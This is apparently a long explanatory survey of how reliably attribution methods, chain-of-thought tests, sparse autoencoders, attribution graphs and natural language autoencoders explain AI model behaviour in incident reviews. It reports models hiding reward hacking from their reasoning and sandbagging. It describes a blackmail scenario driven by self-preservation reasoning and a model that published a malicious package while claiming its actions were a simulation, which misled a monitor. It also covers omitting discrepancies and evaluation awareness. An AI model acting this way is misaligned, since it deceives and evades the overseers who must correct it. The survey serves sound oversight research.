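Different explanation methods often give different answers about the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who regularly used explanation tools. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They cared mainly about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. One described a refused loan where a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal under one method and against it under another. They cared little about the exact scores, which 24 of them thought could not be compared between methods.

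The researchers derived six measures from these interviews. The first is the share of top features that two methods have in common. Three stricter versions also require the same rank, the same sign, or both. The remaining two compare how the two methods order the features the user cares about, either across the whole list or pair by pair.

They then compared six methods, including LIME, a sampling version of SHAP and integrated gradients, on several kinds of data. For a network that predicted whether a criminal defendant would get a high risk score, the methods shared a fair number of top features but often ranked them differently. The overlap is weak evidence of agreement, because the data had only seven features and the measure used the top five, so two random lists would share 71% of them on average. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same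 rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. Random rankings would match about 2% of the time, so the methods agreed more than chance, but not by enough to be of much use.

Agreement also depended on how finely the methods divided the input. LIME and SHAP ranked patches of a photograph in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. For single pixels, the correlation was 0.001 between the rankings from integrated gradients and those from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the input.

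On the tables of personal data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with gradients multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Theory would predict this, because the first pair measures the slope at the input, while the second also accounts for how far each feature is from zero or from a baseline. A disagreement between the pairs therefore does not prove that either is wrong, and may only mean that the user has not decided which of these quantities to measure.

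Few people in the study resolved disagreements by measuring faithfulness. When the researchers showed 25 students, academics and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations, about a third of the reasons for choosing one were that it matched intuition better, which is a test of plausibility. Another third concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recently it was published. The paper's best-known figure is that 86% of respondents relied on arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know what to do about disagreements in their own work, but that is 12 of 14 people, so the percentage should not carry much weight. Only two of the 14 said they would measure faithfulness.

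*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This would spare users some confusion, but agreement would no longer be evidence that the explanations are correct, because the developer would have trained for it. A developer can also build a model that makes LIME and SHAP explanations misleading.

### Language models

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, so an attribution method must score the prompt again for each new token and then combine the results. Deleting words from a sentence is also a problem because it leaves broken text. One way to reduce this problem is to keep the sentence and randomly blank out the model's internal representation of some words, with the probability set by each word's score.

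Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a serious flaw in an earlier version of this test. A method that gave high scores to many words kept more of the text, and this alone improved its result. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words on average, while DeepLIFT kept about 20. Random scores therefore ranked as more faithful than all six established methods in that comparison when the test kept the important words. The blurred heat maps had similarly come out ahead because of a property unrelated to the model.

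Huang and Chan corrected the test so that every method keeps the same amount of text on average. They compared eight methods and a random control on two language models, with seven and eight billion parameters, using film reviews, yes-or-no questions, why-questions about short stories, and biographies. All eight methods beat the random control on both models when they kept the high-scoring words. When they removed those words instead, the random control beat three methods on one model, and on the other it beat two and tied with a third.

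Grad-ELLM, the paper's own method, combines gradients with the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word draws on the others. It did best in the removal test on both models. Its lead over the random baseline was tiny on one model (0.520 against 0.499) and larger on the other (0.919 against 0.779), but nearly three-quarters of the larger lead came from the yes-or-no questions. No method was clearly best in the test of keeping words.

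The methods generally beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than half of the text. This is the most important result for an investigator because people who use a heat map look at the few brightest words. Huang and Chan cannot tell whether the methods rank the top words wrongly or whether the models just need a lot of context to do anything sensible. Until that is known, there is little reason to trust the top five words of such a map.

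An example from the Grad-ELLM paper shows how highlighting only a few words can mislead. A reviewer wrote that there was "very little positive" about a film. Other methods tended to highlight "positive" or words near it, which makes no sense as the reason for a negative verdict, while Grad-ELLM highlighted the whole phrase.

The comparison did not include relevance propagation, which had looked promising on images. The closest method tested was DeepLIFT, a 2017 method that Ghorbani and colleagues describe as an improved version of relevance propagation. DeepLIFT came second in the removal test on both models, but on one of them it was barely ahead of random (0.517 against 0.499). These results are only indirect evidence about relevance propagation itself.

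Researchers have also applied attribution to features inside a language model instead of words in the prompt. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested this on 116 features from a sparse autoencoder. The researchers artificially strengthened features and compared the effects on the output with the attribution scores. SHAP and integrated gradients weakly predicted the size of an effect, with correlations of about 0.26 to 0.28, but essentially failed to predict whether it would be positive or negative (−0.05 in the simpler of two set-ups). The weights of a linear probe, a very simple classifier, predicted the direction much better, with a correlation of 0.41.

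Bilodeau and colleagues had proved that complete, linear methods such as these are not guaranteed to predict the direction of an effect, and in this case they failed to do so. A reviewer could reasonably use the scores to pick which features to test first, but should not conclude from them that suppressing a feature would make a model safer.

### Context or memory

Many incidents involve material in a model's context, such as a web page or the output of a tool. Context attribution scores each piece of this material for its influence on the answer. It is probably the most useful kind of attribution for a review, but the model may already have learned the answer in training, a problem that did not arise with image classifiers.

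Suppose a model writes a short biography from a document, and an investigator then deletes the sentence that gives the person's birthplace and runs the model again. If the person is famous, the model may still write the right birthplace because it learned it in training. The deletion test then suggests that the sentence had no influence, although the model may well have used it the first time. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports that such prior knowledge limited the effect of removing sentences for every method tested.

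*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) compares attribution methods on two models with eight billion parameters each. One method, ContextCite, removes many random combinations of passages and fits a simple linear model to the results. Another, AttriBot, estimates the effect of removing each passage on its own. ContextCite was best at predicting the effect of removing combinations, and AttriBot was best at finding the single passage whose removal mattered most. Each did best on the measure closest to its own design, so the choice between them depends on what the investigator wants to know.

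The scores from every method were about as accurate as random guessing at identifying whether the model had taken its answer from the context or from memory.

An earlier experiment shows how this can produce a false explanation. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025), researchers changed the answer in a document and looked at cases where the model ignored the change and answered from memory. The part of the model's attention that they used for attribution still focused on the altered answer, so a reviewer would have attributed the model's answer to a document that contradicted it. Adding the attribution scores to the prompt did make models stick more closely to the document, but that doesn't show that the scores explain answers the model has already given.

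Another old worry is that deleting parts of an input makes it unnatural. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that a deletion test is valid only if the model's training prepared it for inputs with parts missing. Hooker and colleagues had dealt with this by training a new model after the deletion. Preparing the original model in advance is better, because the investigator can then test the same model that failed. But this doesn't help with models that developers have already trained in the ordinary way, which describes most models a reviewer will meet.

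For those models, the most solid recent progress is in doing the deletions with less computation. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates the effect of removing each piece of context, with a proven limit on the error. The number of model runs it needs depends on the accuracy required and not on the number of pieces, so an investigator could in principle check thousands of passages with the computation normally needed for a few dozen. Halving the permitted error roughly doubles the computation. Faster methods based on gradients or simple stand-in models have no such guarantee and can fail when passages affect each other. The guarantee depends on the model being stable in a technical sense, which the researchers checked on a model with only one billion parameters.

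An accurate score can still mislead a reviewer. If two web pages carried the same malicious instruction, the algorithm would give each a score near zero, as with the mail filter's two warning signs. An investigator should therefore also try removing similar passages together.

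## Experiments on whether a model's stated reasoning is its real reasoning

The 2026 agent reviews relied far more on what models wrote than on attribution scores. But Anthropic had to withdraw its July explanation after taking Claude's statements about simulation at face value.

Unlike a heat map, a chain of thought is text that the model writes before answering and can then draw on. It may therefore help produce the answer as well as describe how the model reached it. Researchers test the description by checking whether it mentions something they know influenced the answer. They test the text's effect on the answer by changing the text and seeing whether the answer changes.

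### Planting a hint

Researchers can be sure what influenced an answer if they supply the influence themselves. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced this design for chains of thought in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority, and found that models' answers shifted while their reasoning never mentioned the feature.

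The usual version has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)."
3. Keep the case only if the answer has changed and the new answer is the one in the hint. *Inference-Time-Compute* states this condition explicitly.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested models with six kinds of hint, including the user's own opinion and an answer key in the question's metadata. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The study also examined models that reinforcement learning had led to use the hints more, a form of reward hacking. They mentioned those hints less than 2% of the time. This is the most worrying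 figure for incident reviews because reviewers often suspect reward hacking.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained networks. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of the six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those with a hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and a model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Models were least likely to acknowledge a hint that came from an earlier answer in the same conversation (35.5%).

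A keyword search found some acknowledgement of the influence in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the influence but suppress the acknowledgement when they answer. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a reviewer who has only the final answers will miss many of these acknowledgements.

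### What the percentage depends on

The method used to decide whether a passage acknowledges a hint can change the result considerably. Young describes three automated classifiers whose acknowledgment rates for the same 10,276 cases differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about the user's opinion, some of the classifiers agreed with each other barely more often than chance.

The figure for DeepSeek-R1 has the same weakness. When researchers repeated Anthropic's test in 2026, they got a rate close to the published one with Claude 3 Opus as the judge, but a much higher rate when Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same transcripts. Without a set of correct labels, nobody can tell which judge is right.

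Luck matters as well. Models vary from run to run, so an answer may switch to the hinted option although the hint had no influence, and the reasoning then has nothing to acknowledge. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, deal with this by running a model many times with and without a change to its prompt or surroundings:

effect = p₁ − p₀

p₁ is the share of runs that show the behaviour with the change, and p₀ is the share without it. If a change has no effect, p₁ will still exceed p₀ by chance on nearly half of the questions. OpenAI's original method kept all those questions. In a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly, keeping them made the reasoning appear to become less informative late in training. Guan and colleagues now use some of the runs to select questions with a clear effect and the rest to measure it. With this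 correction, too few questions remained late in training to support any conclusion.

All thirty models in the 2026 replication followed some hints, although Anthropic's recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, had described hint tests as unworkable because newer Claude models hardly used the hints. The models followed hints less often when the hinted answer was wrong, but when they did follow a wrong hint, they acknowledged it more often. The median gap in acknowledgement between wrong and correct hints was 34 percentage points. It fell to 19 after the researchers removed questions that a model sometimes got right without a hint, so lucky correct answers had caused part of the gap.

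The visible reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models rarely mentioned the hints they followed. That result is hard to interpret because the newest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users only a summary of their reasoning, and the summary may have left out mentions that were in the full reasoning.

Young cites a similar result from logic puzzles, where DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A reviewer investigating an incident may therefore have a fair chance of finding a mention of something that misled the model. But the model may well not mention a leaked answer key that gave it correct answers.

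Some researchers object to the hint test. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that it treats incomplete explanations as unfaithful, when any short text must leave out much of what happens in a network. For some models, more than half of the reasoning texts that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that people also leave factors out when they explain their decisions. This is a fair defence of reasoning texts in general, but it helps a reviewer only if the missing factor was unimportant, and the hint test counts cases where the factor changed the answer.

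Models also leave things out of their reasoning when nobody has planted a hint. Anthropic warns that chains of thought leave things out, citing Betley and colleagues (2026) and the Mythos 5 system card. Evans, an AI safety researcher, describes models that favour their own values in their answers without disclosing this in their reasoning. In one example, a user mentions a possible investment in an AI company and asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop. A researcher could not detect such a bias from a single answer and would have to compare answers to different versions of the question, such as one that leaves out the investment.

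### Cutting and editing the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested whether models use the reasoning they write. In one test, called early answering, they cut off the reasoning partway through and had the model answer at once. If the answer is the same as before, the model did not need the rest of the reasoning. In another, they inserted a mistake into the reasoning and let the model continue. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) explains that early answering tests whether the model needs its reasoning, while an inserted mistake tests whether the reasoning constrains what comes next.

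Lanham and colleagues found that the effect of a model's written reasoning on its answer varied widely between tasks. A 2025 study described in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that 30% to 60% of the steps that open-weight reasoning models wrote had minimal effect on their answers to maths questions. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* reports that models often continue reasoning after they have settled on an answer, and that how often they do this depends on the task's difficulty. Stopping them early shortened the text by up to 68% with little loss of accuracy.

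A step that can be removed without changing the answer may still have been part of the model's real reasoning. If a model checks its arithmetic and finds no mistake, removing the check changes nothing, but the check could have changed the answer if there had been a mistake. Results from inserted errors are also ambiguous. If a researcher falsifies a step and the model still gives the right answer, the answer may not depend on the written reasoning, or the model may have detected the error and corrected it.

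### Resampling one sentence at a time

Another drawback of handwritten edits is that the model might never have written such sentences itself. Macar and colleagues avoided this by having the model write the replacements. They studied a fictional scenario in which models blackmail someone, apparently to protect themselves. For each of four models, they took 20 chains of thought that had ended in blackmail, restarted the model at each sentence 100 times, and compared what happened when the new sentence had a different meaning.

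Models often wrote the removed idea again a few lines later. The researchers therefore kept removing it until it no longer reappeared, and counted how many attempts this took. They measured the outcome only in runs where the idea did not come back.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", took about one to four attempts to remove, and removing them hardly changed the outcome. The measured effect was equivalent to shifting a 50-50 decision by about two to four percentage points. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had more influence. A reviewer who cited the line about survival as the motive, because it was the most striking, would probably have chosen one of the least important sentences.

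But removing a sentence does not remove whatever led the model to write it. A tendency towards self-preservation could affect the model's choices without appearing in the text, so the experiment is better evidence about the written reason than about the motive.

Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Sentences written by hand or taken from other transcripts had little effect on average. Similar sentences that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the blackmail. Earlier editing experiments may therefore have underestimated how much the reasoning matters. Handwritten text can still have a large effect, though. The opening that Anthropic wrote for its internal research model stopped that model in every replay.

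Another of their experiments shows that a hint can affect a model's answer through reasoning that never mentions the hint. The researchers took 40 questions where a hint had changed a model's answers, and for each found a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then added this text, one sentence at a time, to a prompt without the hint. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they added more sentences, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had apparently influenced many small choices in the reasoning, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often in reasoning produced with a hint.

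Results differ on what happens when researchers remove a model's statements about being tested from its reasoning. In a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, described in The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, removing these statements made covert misbehaviour more common, and adding them made it less common. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add a particular kind of annotation to their code more often when the context resembled a test. Resampling removed every detected statement about testing, but a gap between test and ordinary contexts remained, of 7% in one model and 65.3% in another. Because this habit was deliberately trained, it may depend less on the written reasoning than a habit a model picks up by itself. Still, a reviewer cannot assume that a model that never mentioned a test was unaware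 of it.

### Asking the model afterwards

A model may leave something out of its stated reasoning but mention it when asked. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) found that 11 models rarely mentioned hints unprompted but admitted noticing them when asked directly. Requiring the models to report hints also made them report hints that weren't there. An admission is therefore convincing only if the model, when asked the same question about a case without a hint, says it didn't notice one.

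OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested asking a model follow-up questions, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", after it had finished its answer. The replies generally helped a monitor, another model that checks for misbehaviour, judge what had happened. They helped most when the first model had originally written little reasoning. Much of the benefit came from the new chain of thought that the model wrote before replying, and the reply alone helped less. Investigators who question a model should therefore save this chain of thought along with the reply.

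Models may sometimes fail to report their reasoning because they are unable to. *Do models say what they learn?* describes a small model that researchers trained to make loan decisions with a simple bias, such as approving all Canadian applicants. The model learned to decide entirely by attributes like nationality but rarely gave them as reasons. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* tested models on several tasks, including one that they almost certainly cannot solve without computing a known intermediate step. If a model solves that task but cannot describe the step, its account is incomplete even though it has no obvious incentive to hide the step.

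This is a problem for any review that asks a model why it acted. Like the shopper who explained her choice of tea, the model may answer sincerely without having access to the cause.

### When the text has to do the work

Following a hint in a multiple-choice question takes almost no reasoning, so a model can easily do it without writing anything down. An attack that lasts hours takes far more. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* suggests treating a chain of thought as a scratchpad for tasks that need planning or memory, rather than as a narrative about the model's reasoning. If the model can't do a task without the scratchpad, important steps should appear there.

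Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured how much models can do without written reasoning. GPT-5.5 could answer questions that take a person about three minutes, with 50% reliability, and the length of question that frontier models can answer this way has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in the incident where it published a malicious package, so it very probably needed written reasoning to carry out its plan. But a person can decide to ignore a rule or settle on an excuse in well under three minutes, so a model could probably do either without writing it down. A model's written reasoning is therefore likely to be better evidence of how it carried out an attack than of why it was willing to.

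OpenAI used 13 evaluations to measure how useful a model's chain of thought is for monitoring it. Some changed the model's circumstances and checked whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning why the behaviour had changed. Others used problems with few possible solutions, or outcomes researchers could verify, such as cheating on a programming task. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. The reasoning was much less informative in one test of sycophancy.

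Guan and colleagues argue that a model's written reasoning does not have to be fully faithful for a monitor to use it. A model doing long multiplication may not write down that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the calculation. OpenAI plans to report monitorability results in the system cards for its most advanced reasoning models, and has added them to several earlier cards.

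In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score whether a person can follow a model's chain of thought and whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Several leading models of the time scored highly on difficult problems. These scores are weaker evidence of faithfulness than an experiment that changes the text, because a chain of thought can contain all the necessary reasoning even if the model reached its answer some other way. Emmons and colleagues also warn that their method does not replace tests against models that are deliberately evasive.

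Barez and colleagues (2025) go further in *Cot Is Not Explainability*, arguing that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy interpretation of a model. This is compatible with OpenAI's results, since a chain of thought can help a monitor predict misbehaviour on average and still give the wrong reason in the particular case that a post-incident review is trying to explain.

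The Claude incidents show that a model's written reasoning can help or mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, because the claims about a simulation led it to classify the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. In the internal research model's case, the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written about the harm it caused. Running a monitor both with and without the reasoning would guard against both problems but cost roughly twice as much.

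### How training can spoil the evidence

If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. If the developer has no other way to detect the cheating, both behaviours get the same score. Training may then teach the model to stop mentioning cheating, which would make its reasoning look better but leave reviewers with less information.

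According to the commentator Zvi, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, OpenAI found in 2025 that models under enough direct training pressure on their chain of thought learned to hide their intentions there and kept reward hacking. OpenAI now aims to avoid strong pressure of this kind.

A developer can also apply this pressure by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed Claude Mythos Preview's chain of thought to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least the second such accident. The accident doesn't prove that the model learned to hide anything, but if its chain of thought shows no bad intent, that is now weaker evidence that it had none. Developers should disclose such accidents when they rely on a model's reasoning in a review.

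Less direct pressures could have a similar effect. Length limits encourage a model to write less of its reasoning, and a model may learn to avoid reasoning that tends to lead to low-scoring answers. OpenAI looked for such damage in two of its large training runs and found no meaningful decline. It acknowledges that two runs are little evidence and that much larger ones could behave differently.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) also warns that models may reveal less in their written reasoning if they know that someone monitors it. Some experimental models do part of their reasoning in numbers instead of words, so reviewers would have less to read even if training never penalised the text.

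### Omission, rationalisation and deception

A model's account of its action can mislead in several ways, and each calls for different evidence. The account may omit something that influenced the action. It may be a rationalisation, giving reasons that did not produce the action. It may also be deliberate deception, in which the model has the true explanation available but writes a false one to mislead a reader.

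| Test | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a hint | Omission of a known influence | Whether the model could have reported it |
| Cut the reasoning short | An answer settled before the later reasons | Whether the later text was a real check |
| Remove a stated reason by resampling | A reason that had no effect, which suggests rationalisation | What did cause the action |
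| Change the facts behind a stated reason | An action that does not depend on the stated belief | Whether the model held the belief |
| Vary who will supposedly read the answer | An account that depends on its audience, which may indicate deception | Which version is true |

Researchers have also induced rationalisation by altering a model's activations to push it towards a wrong answer. In the reasoning it then wrote, the model sometimes stated correct facts but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them, and sometimes invented false facts that supported the answer.

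Deception is much harder to establish, because a researcher has to show that the model had the truth available when it wrote something else. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined solutions in which a model took a clearly illogical step without acknowledging it. In a separate session, Claude 3.7 Sonnet marked a step as illogical in all 13 of its confirmed cases, and the paper suggests that the strongest models are aware of such errors. But Claude also marked illogical steps in 40 of the 56 other solutions, so it tended to find fault with solutions in general. Recognising an error on rereading also doesn't show that the model knew about it while writing.

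Anthropic found that Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more often in supposedly private answers. This comes closer to a test of deception, but the changed wording of the question could also explain the difference. A better experiment would use several versions of both the public and the private question, in cases where the researchers know the true answer.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* gives some reason to doubt that models can keep up an elaborate deception in their reasoning. But omitting a fact takes far less control than maintaining a false story, and the hint tests show that models often omit facts that changed their answers.

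## Experiments on methods that read a model's internals or training data

A model's written reasoning may omit the cause of an action, and the model may be unable to identify that cause when asked. Investigators can instead examine the network's activations or its training examples. But these methods usually rely on a second network that makes activations readable or a formula that estimates the effect of retraining, and these introduce their own errors.

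### Sparse autoencoders

Few of the numbers in an activation correspond to anything a person would recognise. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites them as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here h is the activation, b is a constant, each d is the direction the SAE has learned for one feature, and each f measures how active that feature is. Training adjusts the dictionary of directions so that the sum comes close to h while nearly all the f values stay at zero. Researchers then name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most.

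If an SAE's dictionary contained the concepts a model really uses, two SAEs trained on the same model should learn the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. When the SAEs had about 131,000 features and were trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Different seeds also gave different features across three language models and several SAE designs. The overlap was smaller in the state-of-the-art TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, than in an older design that penalises the features' total activity.

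A feature that does not recur across training runs may still be valid. One SAE may have a single feature for dogs where another has several for different breeds, and both may describe the activations accurately. But a reviewer can infer very little from a missing feature, since an SAE with no feature for deceiving the user might have had one if training had started from another seed. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that an SAE can function well without having reproducible features.

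The labels given to features are also uncertain. According to a post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, features can activate on similar passages and promote similar words but still affect the model's behaviour differently. A reviewer who finds a feature labelled "deception" should therefore strengthen or suppress it and see how the model's behaviour changes.

An investigator who already knows what to look for can train a linear probe on labelled activations, for example from harmful and harmless requests, which takes fewer resources than training a sparse autoencoder (SAE). *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared classifiers that used SAE features with probes on the raw activations and found no consistent advantage for the SAEs. The remaining advantage of SAEs is that investigators don't have to choose a concept in advance, which matters when the cause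 of an incident is unknown.

### Attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are active at one point in a network, but not how one leads to another. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, are meant to trace those connections for a single prompt.

Researchers start by building a replacement model, in which sparse features trained to imitate some of the network's layers take the place of those layers. For the prompt they are studying, they add error terms to supply whatever the features miss, and they copy the original model's attention pattern. The replacement then gives the original's exact output on that prompt, and researchers can calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They drop the weak connections to get a graph small enough to read.

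The exact match is not evidence that the graph is right, because the error terms guarantee it. If the step that interests a reviewer falls inside an error term, the graph shows only that something unidentified had an effect there. The graph also doesn't explain the attention pattern, which is copied. This matters when an agent has ignored an instruction, because the reviewer may mainly want to know why the model paid so little attention to it.

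Researchers check a graph by suppressing or strengthening a feature in the original model and seeing whether the output changes as the graph predicts. A failed prediction is evidence against the graph, although another pathway in the network may have compensated for the change. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic reported that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. The published examples are successes, so they show what a graph can reveal when the method works.

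Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used a graph to investigate a small failure of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus answered 491 and did not mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. In the graph, an "ends in 91" feature that was active while the model read the question outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result. This accounts well for where the number came from, but it does not explain why the model did not mention the discrepancy.

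### Turning activations into sentences

The text from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) is much easier to read than a graph. An NLA consists of two networks, both of which start as copies of the model under study. Each training step works as follows:

1. Researchers record an activation, h, while the model reads some text.
2. The verbaliser receives h in place of one word of a fixed prompt and writes a short explanation.
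3. The reconstructor reads only the explanation and predicts the activation, ĥ.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h, and uses reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for explanations that make the prediction accurate.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Anthropic's NLAs for Claude reached 0.6 to 0.8.

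This loop does not require the explanation to be true or even readable. Some early runs produced garbled text while the score went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin by training both networks on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guesses what a model reading a given passage would be attending to. The NLA learns its style of explanation from those guesses.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that a sentence from an NLA can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. Similarly, a library's shelf mark is enough to find the right book but doesn't describe its contents.

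In one experiment, researchers started an NLA on implausible statements instead of sensible guesses, then trained it in the normal way. Its final reconstruction score was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the standard version, according to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Yet 99.3% of its statements were implausible, as *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports. A normally trained NLA is not necessarily as wrong, but the reconstruction score barely differs between the two, so any confidence in the normal version has to come from other tests.

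*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reverses individual claims in an explanation and measures how much worse the reconstruction becomes. In some cases the reconstruction depended on false claims. A LessWrong post, *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation*, suggests this may happen because even a wrong name helps the reconstructor recognise a passage about a particular man. For example, an NLA might produce "James is alive" when the text was about Mike. In the post's small study, mostly of one model, about 90% of such specifics were false, but the reconstructor relied heavily on them.

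### How much of the text is false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs make false claims about the input text (confabulate) at a substantial rate. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details. For instance, when the input was about Korean historical records, an NLA named a chronicle that the text had not mentioned. Claims that recurred at several nearby words were also more likely to be true.

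In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. They used a separate language model to split each explanation into single claims and compare them with the source text. They measured how informative the explanations were by having a language model that saw only the explanation answer questions about features of the text, such as its topic or tense, and pick the true continuation from ten candidates.

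| Model the NLA reads | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the explanation they occupy | Questions about the text answered correctly | True continuation picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

The explanations were informative but mostly unsupported. For example, one source text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA correctly identified that the passage was about somebody's real name, but it suggested three wrong names, Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

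The error rates probably overstate how badly the NLAs describe activations. An activation may contain the model's expectation of what comes next, and an accurate report of that expectation would count as unsupported if the text had not yet mentioned it. The rates may also differ for Anthropic's own NLAs on Claude. But invented names are clearly mistakes, and incident reviews often depend on details. Whether a model believed a particular company was real, for example, is a detail more like the singer's name than the topic.

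The two groups found different effects of further training. Anthropic's researchers found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models and found that confabulation rose as reconstruction improved. Their combined measure of confabulation and bad writing correlated with the reconstruction score at 0.78 to 0.96. Any two quantities that rise during the same training run will correlate, so this doesn't prove that better reconstruction causes more confabulation, but it is some evidence that longer training won't fix the problem.

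Lek and colleagues also found that the usual reward ignores some information. Suppose an activation could point left, right, up or down with equal probability, and an explanation correctly narrows it to left or right. The average of the possible directions is still zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess does not improve and the verbaliser gets no reward for the added information. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards an explanation for narrowing the range of possible activations. It kept much of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in confabulation, although it too can reward unsupported wording.

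### Evidence that NLA text means something

Researchers can test an NLA's text without relying on the reconstruction score by editing the text and seeing whether the model's output changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the model had written the second line, the NLA's text mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" as its rhyme and most often used "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

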